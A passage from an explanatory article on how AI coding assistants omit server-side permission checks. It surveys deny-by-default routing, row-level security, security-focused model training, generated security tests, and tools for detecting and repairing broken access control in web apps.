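Farinha gives no separate result for authorization. The selection depends on words in the task, so it is unclear whether "only admins should see the delete button" would select access-control requirements or only display requirements. The study didn't check whether the selected requirements were the right ones.

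A general reminder to write secure code might achieve much of the same effect. In BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, an instruction to follow security best practices raised the share of working and secure programs from 56% to 66%, and naming the tested weaknesses raised it to 69%. Farinha did not test a general reminder. Farinha also designed the system being tested and had used 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks while setting up the experiment.

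A memory file contains the same text for every task, so the agent has to notice that a line about servers applies to a request about a button. Farinha's method does that matching beforehand and tells the agent to apply the result. The study that found small shifts gave agents harmful advice, while the one that found a large shift gave them protective requirements, so the two results don't contradict each other.

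### Platforms that refuse by default

Instructions can fail without anyone noticing, because an endpoint without a role check appears to work. OWASP's advice to deny access by default reverses this. To follow it, the server for the project list could register all its endpoints through one function:

```js
const whoMay = {
  "GET /api/projects": ["member", "admin"],
  "DELETE /api/projects/:id": ["admin"],
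};

function endpoint(method, path, handler) {
  const roles = whoMay[`${method} ${path}`] ?? [];
  app[method.toLowerCase()](path, requireLogin, (req, res, next) => {
    if (!roles.includes(req.user.role)) return res.status(403).end();
    next();
  }, handler);
}
```

If the assistant adds an endpoint for deleting several projects but doesn't list it in `whoMay`, the endpoint's list of roles is empty and the server refuses everyone. An admin who tries the new feature gets an error, so an ordinary demonstration reveals the omission. The company's owner can also read `whoMay` without understanding the rest of the code.

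The protection covers only endpoints that use this function, so an assistant that writes `app.delete` directly bypasses it. A rule about owners or companies still needs its own check, because `whoMay` contains only roles.

Row-level security also refuses by default, but PostgreSQL leaves it off for new tables, so the protection depends on the platform or on whoever creates the table. This query lists the tables in the `public` schema that lack it:

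```sql
select tablename from pg_tables
where schemaname = 'public' and not rowsecurity;
```

A list of tables with row-level security turned off would have shown whether the five older tables in grith's internal tool were unprotected. It wouldn't include a table whose policy lets every logged-in user delete everything, because row-level security is turned on for that table.

Automatic scans before publication, such as Lovable's, have the same limit if they check only for missing policies. No scan can detect a particular company's rule that members must not delete projects. A platform could still refuse to publish an application with an unprotected table until the owner confirms that the table's contents are public.

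Refusal by default can also lead the assistant to grant too much access. When an admin reports an unexpected 403, the assistant may add every role to the list, much like the function fixes in Deng and colleagues' replay. The person who reports the error should specify who does and doesn't need access, for example "admins can't delete several projects at once, and members still shouldn't be able to".

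### Training on rules that the request leaves out

Many users will keep typing short requests, so developers have also tried to train models to supply the missing rule. In SecureVibe, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on 1,648 examples of four kinds of task:

- implementing a feature from an ordinary request
- implementing a feature with a hint about the likely weakness
- listing the unstated security requirements before writing code
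- writing tests that distinguish a vulnerable version from a secure one

For the delete button, the third task would produce the rule that the server must refuse delete requests from members, and the fourth would produce the negative test for that rule.

After training on only secure solutions, the model wrote more working features for existing projects, but the share that was also secure fell from 13.3% to 9.3%. With the mixture of four tasks, that share was 12.7%, still slightly below the original 13.3%. Both training sets helped when the model built a server program from scratch. The share of programs that were working and secure rose from 18.5% to 27.9% with secure solutions alone and to 32.2% with the mixture.

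The researchers then continued the training with one of two methods. The first rewards an attempt with 1 if it passes functional and security tests, 0.5 if it passes only the functional ones, and −0.5 if it fails both. Take the eight attempts at an admin-only delete button from the earlier example of reinforcement learning, and assume that the two broken ones fail both kinds of test. The same formula now gives these advantages:

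| Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Three that work and have a role check | 1 | +0.96 |
| Three that work without one | 0.5 | +0.11 |
| Two that fail both kinds of test | −0.5 | −1.61 |

Training now strongly favors the three working attempts that include the role check, instead of reinforcing all six equally. But if none of the six included one, each would again get +0.58, and training couldn't reinforce the check because the model never wrote it.

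The second method can help in that case. The model first attempts the task without a hint. The same model is then given a hint about the weakness and predicts each next word of that attempt. Training moves the model's predictions without the hint closer to its predictions with the hint.

SecureVibe raised the share of working and secure programs on BaxBench by 6.9 percentage points. The reward method did best on that benchmark, and the hint method did best on SusVibes. On the 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data, the hint method raised the share from 7.7% (6 tasks) to 19.2% (15 tasks). For access control on BaxBench, the reward method gained more than the hint method, and it also had more successful attempts to learn from.

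Both the reward method and ordinary testing need security tests. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to write them from past repairs in 344 real projects. The agent first states an effect that must never occur and lists several ways an attacker could try to cause it. It then writes tests that try these attacks and check that the effect is absent. The researchers accept a set of tests only if at least one fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one.

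In the project list, the effect is that a member's request deletes project 42. A test in this style would accept a 403, a redirect to the login page, or the success status with zero deleted rows that row-level security produces, as long as the project still exists. It therefore allows for different designs, whereas the negative test shown earlier requires a 403. Both need a companion test in which an admin's delete request succeeds.

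The researchers ran the generated tests and tests written by the projects' programmers on 2,450 working solutions from coding agents. Each set rejected over 98% of the vulnerable solutions. The programmers' tests also rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, often because they required a detail of the original fix, compared with 2.8% for the generated tests. When both sets gave the same result for a solution, the researchers assumed the result was correct, so these figures don't include errors shared by both sets.

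Every agent had a general security reminder or a specific hint, but 1,815 of the 2,450 working solutions (74%) were still vulnerable.

Training a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, on solutions that passed the generated tests raised its share of working and secure solutions from 2.1% to 5.9% on SusVibes and from 0% to 8.5% on new tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript. Training it on solutions that passed the programmers' tests instead raised the share to 4.8% and 6.1%, a difference of only two tasks on each benchmark. Nearly four in five of the model's working solutions were still insecure after training.

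Neither project reports results for requests about buttons. Their tasks leave out the security requirement, so they train models to supply it themselves, as the delete-button request requires. But a model might still take the mention of a screen element to mean that it should change only the interface.

### Checking rules without reading code

People who can't read code may still be able to state what their application must never do. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, let them do this by clicking on the running application. The user selects a button and the things it should change, and FlowCheck turns the selection into a constraint of this form:

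*P*(event | action) = 1 or 0

A 1 means the event must follow the action on every path through the code, and a 0 means it must not follow on any path. For example, *P*(write(cart count) | click(apply promo code)) = 0 requires that applying a promo code never changes the number of items in the cart. FlowCheck uses the analysis tool CodeQL to search the code for a path that breaks the constraint. It doesn't run the application, and it gives the same answer each time for the same code.

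The researchers planted 30 violations in four small web applications, and FlowCheck found all of them with no false alarms. The best of the language models they asked to look for bugs found 26. FlowCheck had an advantage because it had the exact constraints that the planted bugs violated, and the models did not. The result shows that FlowCheck checks constraints correctly, but not that users will think of the right ones.

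FlowCheck can express that clicking "Archive" must never delete a project. If an application keeps its data in the browser, FlowCheck can also express that only the delete button's code may change the stored list. But it can't express "no path lets a member delete", because each check starts from code attached to a user action or page load, and Maya's console command starts from neither. FlowCheck can only rule out paths through the page's code, so an application can pass every constraint about its delete button while the server accepts her request.

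Users could still state permission rules by clicking if the rules were checked differently. A user could select the delete button and choose "admins only", and a program could then record an admin's delete request and resend it from a member's account. This would test whether a member can delete, even though the user stated the rule in terms of the button.

### Finding and repairing open endpoints

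In an existing application, someone first has to find where the checks are missing. For each flaw it finds, ABSENTIA, Duarte and colleagues' route-by-route detection system, reports the property that should hold, the relevant lines of code, a request that would violate the property, and the effect of that request. A programmer can turn this report directly into a negative test.

ABSENTIA found the known flaw in 19 of 30 cases, but in two of those it also reported the flaw in the repaired version, which leaves 17 fully correct results. Of the 11 flaws it missed, three were on routes it never found and eight were on routes it read but misjudged. A second model confirmed only about half of its reports, so a user who can't read code would have trouble telling which ones to act on.

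Repeated runs can help, since the results vary. On the eight smallest test cases, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%. After a code change, ABSENTIA can reuse its results for routes whose files haven't changed, so it has less to analyze when checking whether an assistant has just removed a permission check.

This approach could miss the rule for the delete button. ABSENTIA works out the rules from the server's code and data, but in the faulty project list the admin rule appears only in `ProjectList.jsx`. An agent that doesn't open that file could reasonably conclude that members may delete projects. A reviewer can compensate by listing every place where the browser code checks a user's role and looking for the matching check on the server.

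Once someone has found and described a flaw, current agents usually repair it. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* reports an experiment with 46 real flaws from six open-source applications, including the file-storage server Nextcloud. The researchers define a good repair with two sets of requests. If *P* is the intended policy and *P*′ is what the code does, then:

Vulnerable = { *q* : *P*(*q*) = deny and *P*′(*q*) = allow }

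Overrestricted = { *q* : *P*(*q*) = allow and *P*′(*q*) = deny }

The server accepts Maya's request to delete project 42 when it should refuse it. If owners may delete their own projects, an admin-only check would wrongly refuse their requests. A repair has to block the reported attack without newly blocking any permitted request. The researchers tested both conditions on the running applications, and for forbidden changes they checked the database instead of relying on the server's reply.

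Claude Code repaired 79.0% of the flaws and Codex 76.8%, averaged over three runs. Eight models that had to write a repair in a single reply repaired 37.7% on average. Many of their patches had formatting errors and couldn't be applied. Their average rose to 66.0% when they got feedback on those errors and could open other files.

Access to other files mattered because permission rules depend on details elsewhere in the code. One model without that access wrote a check for whether an account was "disabled". The check did nothing because the application had no such property and instead recorded whether an account was "active".

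Unlike an assistant that receives the delete-button request, the agents were given a description of the flaw and the steps for exploiting it, so they didn't have to infer that anything was wrong. They had no network access during the test, but some of the flaws were several years old, and the models may also have seen the official repairs in training.

A user who discovers the open endpoint can give an assistant the same kind of description: "A member can delete any project by sending a DELETE request to `/api/projects/` followed by its number. Only admins and the project's owner should be able to." The assistant should first write a test that expects the member's request to be refused, confirm that the test fails, and then fix the endpoint. Keeping the test in the project will also help catch a later change that removes the check.
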